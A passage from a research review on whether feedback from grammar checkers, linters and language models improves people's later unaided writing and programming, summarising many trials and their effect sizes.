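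All of these students used the program, so their improvement includes whatever they would have learned from eight weeks of writing without it. That learning can be a large share of the improvement. Ngo and colleagues found an average gain of 0.98 when they compared students' writing before and after using a tool, but only 0.59 when they compared users with non-users, although the two figures come from different sets of studies.

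An earlier analysis of the same project by Palermo and Thomson (2018) did include classes without the program. Students who used the program in ordinary lessons wrote better final essays than students in those classes, and students who also learned the strategies wrote the best ones. Ferman and colleagues object that the main outcomes in that trial came from the automated system. Students who spend eight weeks learning what raises their score may get better at earning high scores from the program without getting better at writing for people.

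Another weakness of first drafts as a test is that students may leave the spelling to the program. Unlike a careless exam answer, a careless first draft may show offloading rather than a lack of skill.

### Feedback from language models

Trials of language models often assess the revised draft but not later writing. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), 354 economics students received comments on their essays from teaching assistants. One group received ordinary handwritten feedback. For the other group, the assistants saw AI suggestions that they could adopt, edit or dismiss. The second group revised their essays better, but students can do that without learning anything from the feedback.

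In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 459 upper-secondary students learning English as a foreign language wrote an argumentative essay in English. One group revised it with comments from GPT-3.5, and the other with only a general instruction to revise. The comments improved the revisions by 0.19. The students then wrote a second essay on a different topic. The feedback group scored 0.13 higher on that essay, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26), according to a summary of the trial in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026).

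The benefit may have persisted, since the p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.10 to 0.36, which includes the full 0.19 from the revision. The students had also received machine comments on only one draft, so even a clear null result would be weak evidence about the effect of months of critique. They rated the comments 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the control group rated its instruction, which is far more than the results seem to justify.

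Chen and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kinder and colleagues in which the quality of a judgement was measured separately from the quality of the writing about it. In the trial, 269 trainee teachers in Germany read about a fictitious teacher's assessment of a student, decided whether they agreed, and explained why in a paragraph. One group received comments from GPT-4 on their paragraphs. The other group read a fixed text by experts that gave the right decision and several ways to justify it. Everyone then wrote about a new case, and two raters scored the results without knowing which group each trainee was in.

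The GPT-4 group justified its decisions slightly better (f² = 0.017, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.26) but did not make better decisions. It also wrote considerably longer paragraphs, which may have raised its justification scores. Both groups had good feedback, so the trial measures the benefit of tailoring comments to each person rather than the benefit of feedback. Still, the same split could occur in specification if a manager learned to write a fuller and better-argued rule for urgent emails but kept choosing the wrong emails.

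Different students may need different kinds of critique. *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing* (Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI comments with self-assessment prompts among 801 secondary students. Weaker writers gained more from the AI comments, and stronger writers gained more from assessing their own text. This fits the assistance dilemma's prediction that beginners benefit from more help, and suggests that a tool that always finds the faults first may hold back writers who could find them alone. However, the students had this help with the text that was evaluated, so the experiment does not show whether either kind of help improved their later writing without it.

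Unaided writing is also getting harder to collect outside an exam room. For *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) gathered 2,988 reflective essays from 283 Estonian students, along with the AI feedback on them and the students' appraisals of that feedback. They had to use a classifier to estimate how many of the essays the students had probably written unaided. Students described the feedback as unhelpful in about a tenth of their appraisals, and that share grew towards the end of the semester. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether a semester of feedback improved anyone's writing.

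### Why grammar might fade and structure last

If the contrast in the follow-up figures is real, it may depend on whether the student or the tool fixes the problem, though the meta-analyses did not test this interpretation. A grammar checker often supplies the right word, and the student only has to accept it. Older tools couldn't reorganise an essay, so a student who learned that a paragraph lacked evidence had to find some, which gave them practice that accepting a correction does not. Liu found that direct correction improved a draft but not a different paper, which fits this account. The guidance hypothesis would also predict more dependence on a tool that corrects every error.

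Grammar also consists of many small rules and exceptions. Learning that the past tense of "eat" is "ate" doesn't help with "teach", but a habit of giving a reason for every claim is useful in every essay and easier to remember than 50 corrections.

*The Effects of Teacher Feedback and Automated Feedback*, which reviews research on older tools, describes them as particularly effective on mechanics and grammar but notes criticism of their comments on content and organisation. It would be strange if students learned most from the tools' worst comments, so the comments may not explain the lasting gains. Perhaps the tools took over the proofreading and left teachers free to discuss arguments, as seems to have happened in Brazil, in which case the lasting gains came from the teachers.

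Language models comment on structure much more readily. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a trial by Zhang (2025) with 259 university students, in which AI feedback had its strongest effects on organisation and content. But a language model can also rewrite the whole structure for the student. If structural gains lasted because students had to make the repairs themselves, the gains might not last when a tool makes the repairs for them.

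An experiment could test whether students retain more when they make the repairs themselves. One group would get hints about grammar and finished rewrites of their structure, and the other would get the reverse. If making the repairs matters, the first group should still have its gains in grammar a month later, and the second its gains in structure. If grammar is harder to retain, the gains in grammar should fade in both groups.

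### How close an essay is to a specification

NC Write scores six traits: development of ideas, organisation, style, sentence structure, word choice and conventions. A specification needs the first two. Someone who leaves out a step in an argument may well leave out a condition in an instruction, and either is hard to follow if related points are scattered. Conventions such as spelling and punctuation matter much less. For example, "Escalate urgent emails quickly" is grammatical but doesn't specify which emails are urgent or how soon to escalate them.

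Essays and specifications can even call for opposite word choices. NC Write's scoring engine uses measures such as the number of mature words in a text, and essay writers often vary their vocabulary to avoid repetition. But if a specification says "customer" in one line and "client" in the next, the reader may wonder whether they are the same people. Length is a similar problem. Fleckenstein and colleagues note that both human and machine markers can give too much weight to features such as length, but a longer prompt may work worse, as Yang and colleagues found when they crowded prompts with requirements.

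Completeness also means something different for an essay than for a specification. An essay is complete if it covers what the task asked for, and the marker knows the task. A specification also has to exclude wrong results that nobody mentioned. A student can cover every point in an essay question without imagining how a reader might follow the text and still go wrong.

The Brazilian policy proposal comes closest to a specification, because it has to describe something people should do. Encouragingly, it improved more than anything else in the exam. But markers judged the proposals as part of an essay, and nobody had to carry them out. A proposal to "raise awareness in schools" may earn a good mark even if a school couldn't tell from it what to do.

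Testing whether a text specifies something well would require readers who act on it. Researchers could give each proposal to three school heads separately and ask what they would do first, who would do it and how they would know it had worked. Three colleagues could each follow the support manager's instruction to sort the same 20 emails, and the researchers could count how often they disagreed. The manager could then sort the emails too, which would reveal cases where all three colleagues agreed but had misunderstood what the manager meant.

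## Linters and automated code feedback and their effect on later code

Programmers have worked under automatic critique for decades, and their tools keep old versions of what they write. This makes code a good place to look for learning, at least about the kinds of fault that the tools can detect. The following function should pick out the emails that a support team needs to escalate:

```python
def emails_to_escalate(emails):
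    max_length = 500
    selected = []
    for email in emails:
        if "urgent" in email.subject.lower():
            selected.append(email)
    return selected
```

The function selects every email with the word "urgent" in its subject line. A linter would warn that the function sets `max_length` but never uses it. Linters can also flag functions over a set length, such as 50 statements, so this one would get a second warning if it grew much longer.

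But the manager wanted to find customers who were about to cancel their contracts, and few of them write "urgent" in the subject line. A linter can't detect this mismatch, because nothing in the code shows which emails the manager had in mind. The programmer may also have meant to use the unused variable to treat long emails differently and forgotten to do so. In that case, deleting the line removes the warning but leaves the requirement unmet.

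An automatic grader could catch the wrong selection. It runs a student's program on test inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it gives reference-based critique. But someone, usually the teacher, must first decide which emails the function should return.

AI tools don't always cover more than linters do. *CodeStylist* (2026) presents a language-model tool that comments on naming, formatting, comments, organisation and readability, using each course's own standards. Its developers say it does not assess a program's correctness, efficiency or deeper design.

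### Cleaner code while the feedback is on

*Personalized Learning Analytics Through Static Code Analysis in Computer Science Education* (Horváth, Pietriková and Gurbáľ, 2026) describes a feedback system for programming courses at the Technical University of Košice in Slovakia. Cppcheck looked for possible bugs and poor structure, Clang-format checked the layout, and the system turned their output into friendlier emails. For example, instead of "Magic number used: 42", students read a suggestion to give the number a descriptive name. The abstract reports 76% fewer style violations, 52% fewer potential bugs and 32% fewer structural issues than in a control group.

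These figures are hard to interpret because the abstract describes a controlled experiment with 60 randomly divided students, but the method section describes a study with no random assignment and no formal control group. The three percentages also don't appear in the results section.

Even if the results are accurate, they measure how students performed with help. Students got new feedback with every submission and could remove the faults before the deadline, as Anna did in the invented example. One student reported writing the third assignment with the earlier suggestions already in mind, which is consistent with learning. But Horváth and colleagues did not formally measure transfer, and they leave skill retention to future research.

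Counting violations can also reward bad fixes. One student removed an unused-variable warning by printing the variable, which lowered the count without improving the program. Students fixed style issues more often than design problems, such as overly complicated functions, which are harder to fix but might have taught them more.

New rule violations in students' code are better evidence about learning than corrected ones. *SOBO* (Bobadilla, Glassey and colleagues, 2023) describes a bot that commented on the code of 131 students at KTH, a university in Stockholm. The bot checked each new version against five rules and explained only the rule that the student had broken most often. Students fixed 513 violations of the three most commonly broken rules but introduced more than they fixed. The totals don't show whether new violations became rarer as the course went on, and the study had no comparison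 group without the bot.

*Hyperstyle* (2021) compares 150 Python students who used their learning platforms before a linter was added with 150 who used them afterwards. The second group had four times as many students whose submissions typically had no quality issues. The developers call this circumstantial evidence that the tool helped. It is also unclear how many of the cleaner programs were first attempts rather than corrections of code the linter had already flagged.

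### Which warnings people act on

In *Code Quality Issues in Student Programs*, Keuning, Heeren and Jeuring (2017) analysed 2.6 million snapshots of Java programs written in BlueJ, a programming environment for beginners. They counted how often 23 kinds of problem disappeared between one snapshot and the next. People removed 49% of empty if-statements, many of which were probably unfinished code. They removed only 9% of needlessly complicated true-or-false expressions, and 2% of cases where one unit of the program contained too many functions.

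Most of these people had no linter installed. Those who did had slightly more problems in their code, 19.7 per 1,000 lines compared with 18.2. This is weak evidence against linters, since people chose whether to install one. Most of the files written with a linter also came from users of Checkstyle, which checks coding conventions, while the 23 problems concerned structure and logic. So the result mainly suggests that people who get warnings about conventions don't write better-structured programs. If prose works the same way, a checker for vague words won't teach anyone to notice missing requirements.

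Experience seems to affect whether people can use a warning. *Does Static Analysis Help Software Engineering Students?* (Plösch and Neumüller, 2020) reports a case study in Linz, Austria, of student teams writing their first larger programs, of 3,000 to 5,000 lines. A dashboard checked their code against 448 recommended practices, and the teams could fix whatever they thought worth fixing, with no reward or penalty. Teams with high or moderate experience learned quickly and substantially over the semester, but inexperienced teams had difficulty understanding the problems behind the warnings.

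The dashboard stayed on all semester, so some of what the teams learned may have been how to clear warnings. The difference between the teams is still interesting because the assistance dilemma seems to predict the opposite, that beginners gain most from constant critique. A possible explanation is that a warning about "tight coupling" doesn't help someone who doesn't know what coupling is. A support manager might have the same trouble with a comment that an instruction "lacks acceptance criteria".

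Another way to use a linter is to have students judge its warnings. In *On the use of static analysis to engage students*, AlOmar, AlOmar and Mkaouer (2023) had 65 graduate students run PMD, a Java linter, on software they had not written. Each student picked at least ten warnings of different types and had to decide whether each was a real problem, then either fix the code or justify leaving it alone. This gives students practice in judging critique, which they need when a tool is wrong, and resembles the reviewing that Yu and Schunn linked to better later work. But AlOmar and colleagues did not check whether the students later wrote better code of their own.

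### Seventeen years of open-source code

Courses are too short to show how years of warnings affect a programmer. Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2019), in *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution*, ran PMD over the histories of 54 open-source projects, some spanning 17 years. The number of warnings per line of code fell in most projects, whether or not they used PMD. The change in warnings per line did not differ significantly between years when PMD was part of a project's build (the automatic process that turns code into a working program) and years when it was not.

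Code also got cleaner without PMD, so the improvement in a before-and-after comparison like the one in *Hyperstyle* may have happened even without the linter.

Trautsch and colleagues found that the total number of warnings rose more slowly in years with PMD. They suggest that developers who use it check most of their new code. But if so, the number of warnings per line should also have fallen faster, and it didn't. Another possibility is that these projects were growing more slowly. PMD use was also associated with fewer defects relative to the size of the code, although careful teams may be more likely to adopt a linter.

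None of this shows whether individual developers learned to avoid the faults. A project can improve because its developers make fewer mistakes, because reviewers reject the mistakes, or because better developers join. The history also contains only committed code, which developers may have already run through a linter on their own computers. A better study would follow developers who move from a project with a linter to one without, and count the faults in the new code they write before and after the move. That would come close to an unaided test, and the records needed may already exist.

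### Automatic fixes

Some tools correct faults as well as report them. This is probably harmless for layout, and the argument from calculators applies well there. A formatter follows fixed rules, runs on any computer and doesn't need to know what the program is for.

Fixes to the content of a program are different, because if a tool deletes the line that sets `max_length`, the programmer may never ask why it was there. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kurniawan and colleagues (2023) on automatic program repair. Beginners often struggled to interpret the suggested repairs, which could look very different from their own programs. Students tended to value being told where an error was more than a complete repair.

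The same paper reports an experiment in an online web development course that bears on how much help students need to fix a problem. One version of the AI feedback described up to three problems and gave hints for fixing them, while another described up to three problems without hints. For each assignment, students randomly received one type of feedback or none.

| AI feedback, compared with ordinary error messages | Attempts needed | Time needed |
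|---|---|---|
| Problems described, with hints for repair | 16% fewer | 11% less |
| Problems described, no hints | 18% fewer | 18% less |

These percentages are converted from the paper's model estimates, and the differences between the two rows are small. Still, they show no sign that students worked more slowly when the tool left the repair to them. The analysis covers only assignments that students solved within 30 minutes, so it may exclude the students who needed the hints most, and it doesn't include a later test.

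It still seems unclear whether automatic fixes make people's later code better or worse. Researchers could easily test this with a linter by giving only half of its users a button that applies the correction, then comparing the new code each group writes with the linter off.

### AI feedback on failing programs

*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) covers 6,693 submissions from 215 students in an American Python course. A student whose program failed its tests got a short hint in plain language, an AI-generated test case that the program should fail, or no AI feedback.

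The share of tests that a program passed rose only slightly from one submission to the next, by an average of 1.7 percentage points after a hint, 2.7 after a test case and 2.0 without AI feedback. In every group, fewer than 35% of resubmissions were improvements.

The average change was just as small without AI feedback, so this result does not prove that AI feedback teaches nothing. The measure also covers only the next attempt at the same problem, so even a large increase would not have shown that students could solve a new one. Over a whole problem, the odds of eventually reaching a correct program were 2.3 times as high for students with hints as for students without AI feedback. Heickal and Lan treat this as an association because feedback appeared only after a failed submission.

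The test cases were not associated with significantly more success, perhaps because only 66% of them were valid. The teacher's correct solution would also have failed another 24%, so a student who trusted one of these might have changed correct code. These tests were in effect false requirements, and students could recognize them as false only if they already knew what the program should do.

The course also set optional exercises between the labs, with no AI feedback. Heickal and Lan describe each exercise as a test of the previous lab, and they have released the submissions. Researchers could use these to check whether students who received hints in one lab did better on the exercises that followed, though students who skipped the exercises would be missing from the data.

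A much larger trial, *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*, randomly assigned 8,762 students in an online course to see different kinds of error messages. Students who saw messages written by GPT repeated an error almost a quarter less often. This is a clear benefit, but they still had the GPT-written messages when they tried again.

### Later tasks without the hints

A few trials have tested students with the AI feedback switched off. Pankiewicz and Baker (2023), in *Large Language Models (GPT) for automating feedback on programming assignments*, randomly assigned 132 computer science students in Warsaw to practise with or without hints from GPT-3.5, and 93 of them submitted work. The hints were available on 38 tasks but not on eight others, which were slightly harder. On those eight, the students who had received hints had a lower success rate than the other group over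 the first six attempts, but matched it at the seventh. They also needed about six minutes less per task.

Pankiewicz and Baker suggest that the slow start may be a sign of over-reliance. Both results could also come from a habit of submitting early. A student who expects a hint has a reason to submit a half-finished program, which leads to more failed attempts but doesn't necessarily delay a correct one. The students also still knew how to use the platform's ordinary feedback. While they had hints, they typically opened the details of a failed test after 32% of their incorrect submissions, compared with 71% in the other group. Without hints, the two groups opened the details about equally often.

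Chen and colleagues summarise two later, larger trials. In *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (2025), Zhou and colleagues gave half of 257 beginners GPT-4 feedback on compiler errors, faults that prevent a program from running. The feedback was on for the first half of each module and off for the second. While it was on, students scored slightly higher and spent less time stuck. Almost all of these benefits disappeared once it was off.

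In the other trial, Pankiewicz and Baker (2025) tested 248 students before and after two months of practice, and turned off the AI feedback for the final test. Students who had practised with the feedback scored about the same as the others but finished in 27 minutes instead of 33. They may have learned to deal with errors faster without learning to write more correct programs.

In both trials, the comparison groups practised on the same platform with ordinary error messages. The results therefore suggest that AI feedback added little to what students learned from practice, not that they learned nothing. Neither trial clearly showed the worse performance that the guidance hypothesis predicts once feedback is removed, though the slow start in the 2023 trial comes closest.

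*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with more recent models, found slightly lower success on later work after AI feedback. On final-project steps done without direct AI feedback, students solved 95.6% if they had received AI feedback earlier in the same part of the course, and 98.1% if they had not. But students got feedback only if they had chosen to turn it on and then submitted something incorrect. Those who later received it had also needed more attempts on project steps that they began before their first AI feedback. So the feedback may have gone to students who were already finding the course harder.

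The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Marwan and colleagues with more encouraging results for hint design. Hints with explanations improved the work people did with them. Any later benefit appeared only among people who had also explained the hints to themselves, and only for objectives they had already practised. That finding came from an analysis the researchers added afterwards, so it is tentative and worth testing in another experiment.

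### Students who lean on the grader

Automatic graders can change how students work even when the feedback is only "passed" or "failed". *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) describes students who rerun the tests after every change to a program. These students may make more progress, but they may also come to depend on the tests. Several courses have therefore tried limiting how often students can run them.

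There is some evidence that limiting attempts helps. Keuning and colleagues summarise a study by Pettit and colleagues (2015) of more than 45,000 submissions to an automatic grader. Programs became more complicated with each attempt, as one would expect if students kept adding patches until the tests passed. Students wrote better code when a session limited their attempts. This fits the idea of leaving some drafts unchecked, but it doesn't show that students still wrote better code once the limits were gone.

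Students who ignore an automated grader's feedback probably don't learn much from it. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025) found that students at five American community colleges who checked the feedback more often scored higher on their programming assignments. But keen students may both check feedback more and score higher anyway, and the feedback was available on the scored assignments, so the scores don't show how well students would do without it.

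When students run out of attempts, the Berkeley courses encourage them to invent their own examples and work through them on paper. This is closer to specification than anything the grader does, because to invent an example for `emails_to_escalate`, a student has to choose an email and decide whether it should be on the list.

### Stating what a program is for

A linter checks very consistently whether code follows its rules, and the trials that switched off the AI feedback at least measured what students could do without it. In all of these courses, though, students succeeded by satisfying somebody else's specification, so a student could get full marks from an automatic grader without ever deciding what a program should do.

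"Explain in plain English" questions come closer. They show students a piece of code and ask for its purpose. Chen and colleagues give the example of a function that replaces every occurrence of one number in a list with another. The question rules out a line-by-line description, so students have to work out what the code achieves, which is roughly what they would need to tell someone who was going to build it.

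Chen and colleagues compared feedback from a language model with feedback from teaching assistants on questions that ask students to explain a program's purpose. Human raters scored the model's comments higher on average, although one teaching assistant often wrote the best comment. The study did not test whether students then got better at explaining the next program. Better explanations would still not show that students had improved at choosing a purpose, which is harder because they cannot work it out from finished code.

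The email-sorting test would also measure the harder skill in programmers. They would need to get only the manager's request and sort the emails before writing any code. Those who had learned to ask what "urgent" meant should disagree with the manager less often, regardless of how many warnings their code produced.

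## Experiments that take AI help away and test people alone

Students who had practised programming with AI feedback did about as well as other students once it was turned off. Results varied much more in trials of AI assistants in other subjects. Some groups that practised with AI later scored well below people who had never had it, and others scored well above them. Most of these trials covered school subjects or programming, and in most of them the AI helped people produce an answer, so the results apply only in part to critique tools.

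### Trials in which people did worse

The best-known evidence that AI help can lower unaided performance comes from high-school mathematics lessons in Turkey (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*). Nearly a thousand students worked on practice problems with plain GPT-4, with a version that gave hints and withheld answers, or with no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, practice grades were 48% higher with plain GPT-4 and 127% higher with the hint version. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI.

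The hint version removed most of this harm but produced no gain. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) converted the exam results to effect sizes of −0.19 for plain GPT-4 and −0.01 for hints. Students with hints did far better than the others during practice, but no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 developers on Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once that none of them had used. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and half of them had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and debugging. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (d = 0.738). The often-quoted "17%"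 is the gap in percentage points; the AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the others'. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was largest on debugging, which is probably the part of programming most like finding faults in a specification. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI scored higher because they ran into errors and resolved them on their own. Shen and Tamkin had asked everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have discouraged the AI users from studying the code they received.

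*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each experiment, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solution to every problem. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Effect size |
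|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The figure of −0.45 is probably too large. That analysis included only people who solved at least three of the 12 practice problems, and the AI could solve them for people in the AI group. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group probably lost more of its weakest members. The estimate of −0.20 from the larger experiment on fractions is safer because that experiment screened people with a pretest taken without AI.

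People who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, for example 20% compared with 11% in the smaller fractions experiment. Even if they could have solved every extra problem they skipped, the skipping would explain only about half of the gap in any of the three experiments. The rest came from wrong answers. But nobody's pay depended on correct answers, so the test measured effort as well as ability. A support manager whose bad instructions would hurt customers has more reason to keep trying.

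### Trials in which people did better

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result in their own experiment, with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words. Contractor and Reyes randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70% of those with access used it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 0.28 higher. A week later, it scored 0.21 higher on a new test (p = 0.068), and graders rated its unaided essays 0.24 higher (p = 0.083).

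Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. More students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules of the first test, and without those students the gain falls to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later, which makes the later results more trustworthy in this respect, but both later results just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to office work. The 1,174 participants in Argentina received an email from an imaginary boss, analysed several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. AI raised the quality of the replies by 1.24 among people with less education and 0.83 among people with more. Everyone then had to explain the root cause of the problem without AI and recall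 details of the case. The less educated AI users scored 0.17 higher than their comparison group, and the more educated ones had a small gain that wasn't significant. The questions were about the case they had just worked on, so the results don't show whether they would diagnose a new problem any better.

Two large classroom trials also found gains. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. Students in the AI classrooms gained 0.26 on a final test taken without AI. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* reports that in over 90% of conversations, students worked on understanding the material and did not just ask for answers.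 Google was testing its own product. Teachers also built the lessons around it, so the result reflects the lesson plan as well as the software.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design the AI tools for their own courses. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. They randomly assigned each class to start using its tools immediately or a term later, and compared exam results with those of earlier years, using only exams that ruled out AI. The tools raised scores by 0.32 when weighting students equally (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 when weighting classes equally (0.02 to 0.51).

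Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design their own tools. But the trial had no group with a centrally designed tool, so it can't rule out other explanations. For example, designing a tool may lead an instructor to rethink the course. The instructors also had imperfect control over the AI. One rewrote a prompt several times and still couldn't stop the tool from answering the discussion questions.

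Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier trials and found an average gain of 0.19 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). They included only trials with students, which excludes Shen and Tamkin's developers and Liu and colleagues' online participants. They also left out trials that compared AI with human tutoring or another form of help. The average is therefore a reasonable summary of the effect of giving students AI compared with no extra help, but we can infer little from it about adults at work.

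### Hints compared with answers

One popular explanation for the disagreement is that answers replace thinking, while hints support it. Testing this properly requires randomly assigning people to different kinds of help. Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that randomly steered people towards a particular way of using the same AI. Four of these are the trial by Bastani and colleagues and three trials from 2026, by Hou, Bassner and Franco, each with colleagues. For these four, Contractor and Reyes also give the effect of each kind of use compared with no AI.

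| Trial | How the researchers steered use | Plain AI | Steered use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | The AI gave hints and withheld answers | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Bassner and colleagues, Java programming | The AI was a tutor with built-in support | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Hou and colleagues, construction engineering | Learners followed a structured set of prompts | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Franco and colleagues, Esperanto | Learners read advice on using AI to learn | 0.04 | −0.12 |

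In the other two experiments, Kreijkes and colleagues required people to take notes, which raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.14 compared with using AI freely. Gallegos gave learners written guidance, which raised later scores by 0.22.

Four of the six experiments therefore favour steering, but only the trials by Bastani and Bassner changed the AI's behaviour. The others changed how learners used it. Plain ChatGPT did Bassner's programming students no measurable harm, so a more careful tutor had no loss to prevent. In Bastani's Turkish trial there was a loss, and hints prevented it. Teachers supplied the hints, however, so students with the hint version got better information as well as fewer answers. This may explain why they did so much better during practice, and it means the trial doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers.

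The randomised evidence suggests that hints can protect learning where answers would harm it, but they haven't reliably taught people more than they would have learned alone. Hou and colleagues' guided group is the exception, though that trial had only 95 students in three groups.

Making people start without the AI isn't necessarily better, either. Contractor and Reyes summarise a trial by Fischer and colleagues (2025), in which 334 students in Berlin studied economics from a textbook. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 higher on a later exam than students with the textbook alone. Students who had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 higher than the textbook-only group, which wasn't a significant difference. The trial made these students wait for the tutor, which is different from making them attempt the work first.

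### When people choose their own style of use

Much of the evidence people cite for hints compares users who chose for themselves how to use the AI. In the larger fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who reported using the assistant mainly to get answers solved 65% of the later problems without AI. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%.

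Asking for hints may not have protected them, because people who ask for hints may already differ from people who ask for answers. Another 37 people in the AI group reported not using the assistant at all, and they solved 89%. They did much better than the control group, although both had practised without AI. Some of that difference may be luck, but people who ignore an assistant with all the answers are probably unusual in other ways. The pretest showed no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems, so it could have missed such differences.

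Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average quiz scores were between 65% and 86% in the three patterns where people stayed mentally involved, for example by asking for explanations, and between 24% and 39% in the other three. There were 26 AI users, so each pattern describes about four people.

Contractor and Reyes classified their students' ChatGPT conversations. Students who had the AI do their writing produced essays rated 1.50 above the control group's, but a week later their unaided essays were rated 0.14 below. Students who used it to explain things kept a test advantage of 0.24. Neither the 0.14 deficit nor the 0.24 advantage was statistically significant. This pattern is what one would expect if delegation prevents learning, but only 9% of the AI users (about six people) delegated everything, and they may have been the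 students who cared least about the topic.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to influence how much people relied on help by varying how many points they had to give up for it. The 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. During a 20-minute practice phase, one group could give up 0.1 points to learn the correct position of an object, another could give up 0.18 points, and a third had no help. All three groups solved puzzles alone before and after this phase.

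In the final phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI and 87 for people offered expensive help. The cheap-help group also improved less overall in speed and accuracy than the group without AI, but only by a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). This is weak evidence that easy access to answers slows learning.

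Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they worked alone for longer before asking for help, while the number of requests made no difference once the researchers accounted for that time. This gives some support for having writers look for problems in their own drafts before a tool lists them. But participants chose how long to work alone, so the study doesn't show that working alone for longer would help people who had to be told to do so.

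### What the comparison group did meanwhile

The comparison groups explain some of the disagreement between studies that the difference between hints and answers does not. In the trials with clear losses, people without AI practised the skills they would be tested on. Liu and colleagues' control group worked through the same fraction problems as the AI group and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Shen and Tamkin's control group had to resolve their own errors, then took a quiz that included debugging. The AI groups had the same tasks but could skip much of the practice.

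Contractor and Reyes instead tested students on facts and mechanisms, which AI gave them more time to learn. The two groups spent equally long on the assignment, but students with access to AI spent 5.3 percentage points less of that time on writing and 4.4 points more on reading and searching. Outside an experiment, they might have used the AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored the same.

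AI help also looks better when it is compared with a weak alternative. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested 274 people in mathematics. Those who got ChatGPT's hints gained 17%, while those who got no help gained 1.85%. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and hints written by human tutors wasn't significant. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) made a much stronger comparison in a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools. Pupils taught by Google's LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision did 5.5 percentage points better on new problems than pupils taught by a human tutor alone. Because a tutor supervised LearnLM, the trial tested AI and tutor together.

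This explanation doesn't fit every trial. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) in which 69 young beginners learned Python over ten sessions. Those with an AI that could write code did far better than the others during training (1.67), but about the same on an immediate test without it (−0.05). If losing practice always hurt, they should have done clearly worse on that test. Perhaps beginners who get stuck on every problem don't get much useful practice alone either.

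A critique tool may take away practice in finding faults. A manager who would have reread each instruction and noticed that "urgent" was undefined loses useful practice by using the tool, as students did when given answers in the fractions experiments. A beginner who would have reread it without noticing anything loses less, which is the assistance dilemma again. A fair trial would therefore have the comparison group check its own drafts for as long as the other group spends with the tool.

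### How long the effects last

The developers and the people in the fractions and reading experiments were tested almost immediately after the AI was taken away, so some of their losses may be temporary. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. That feeling could wear off by the next morning or build up over months of use, and they say they can't tell from their experiments which would happen.

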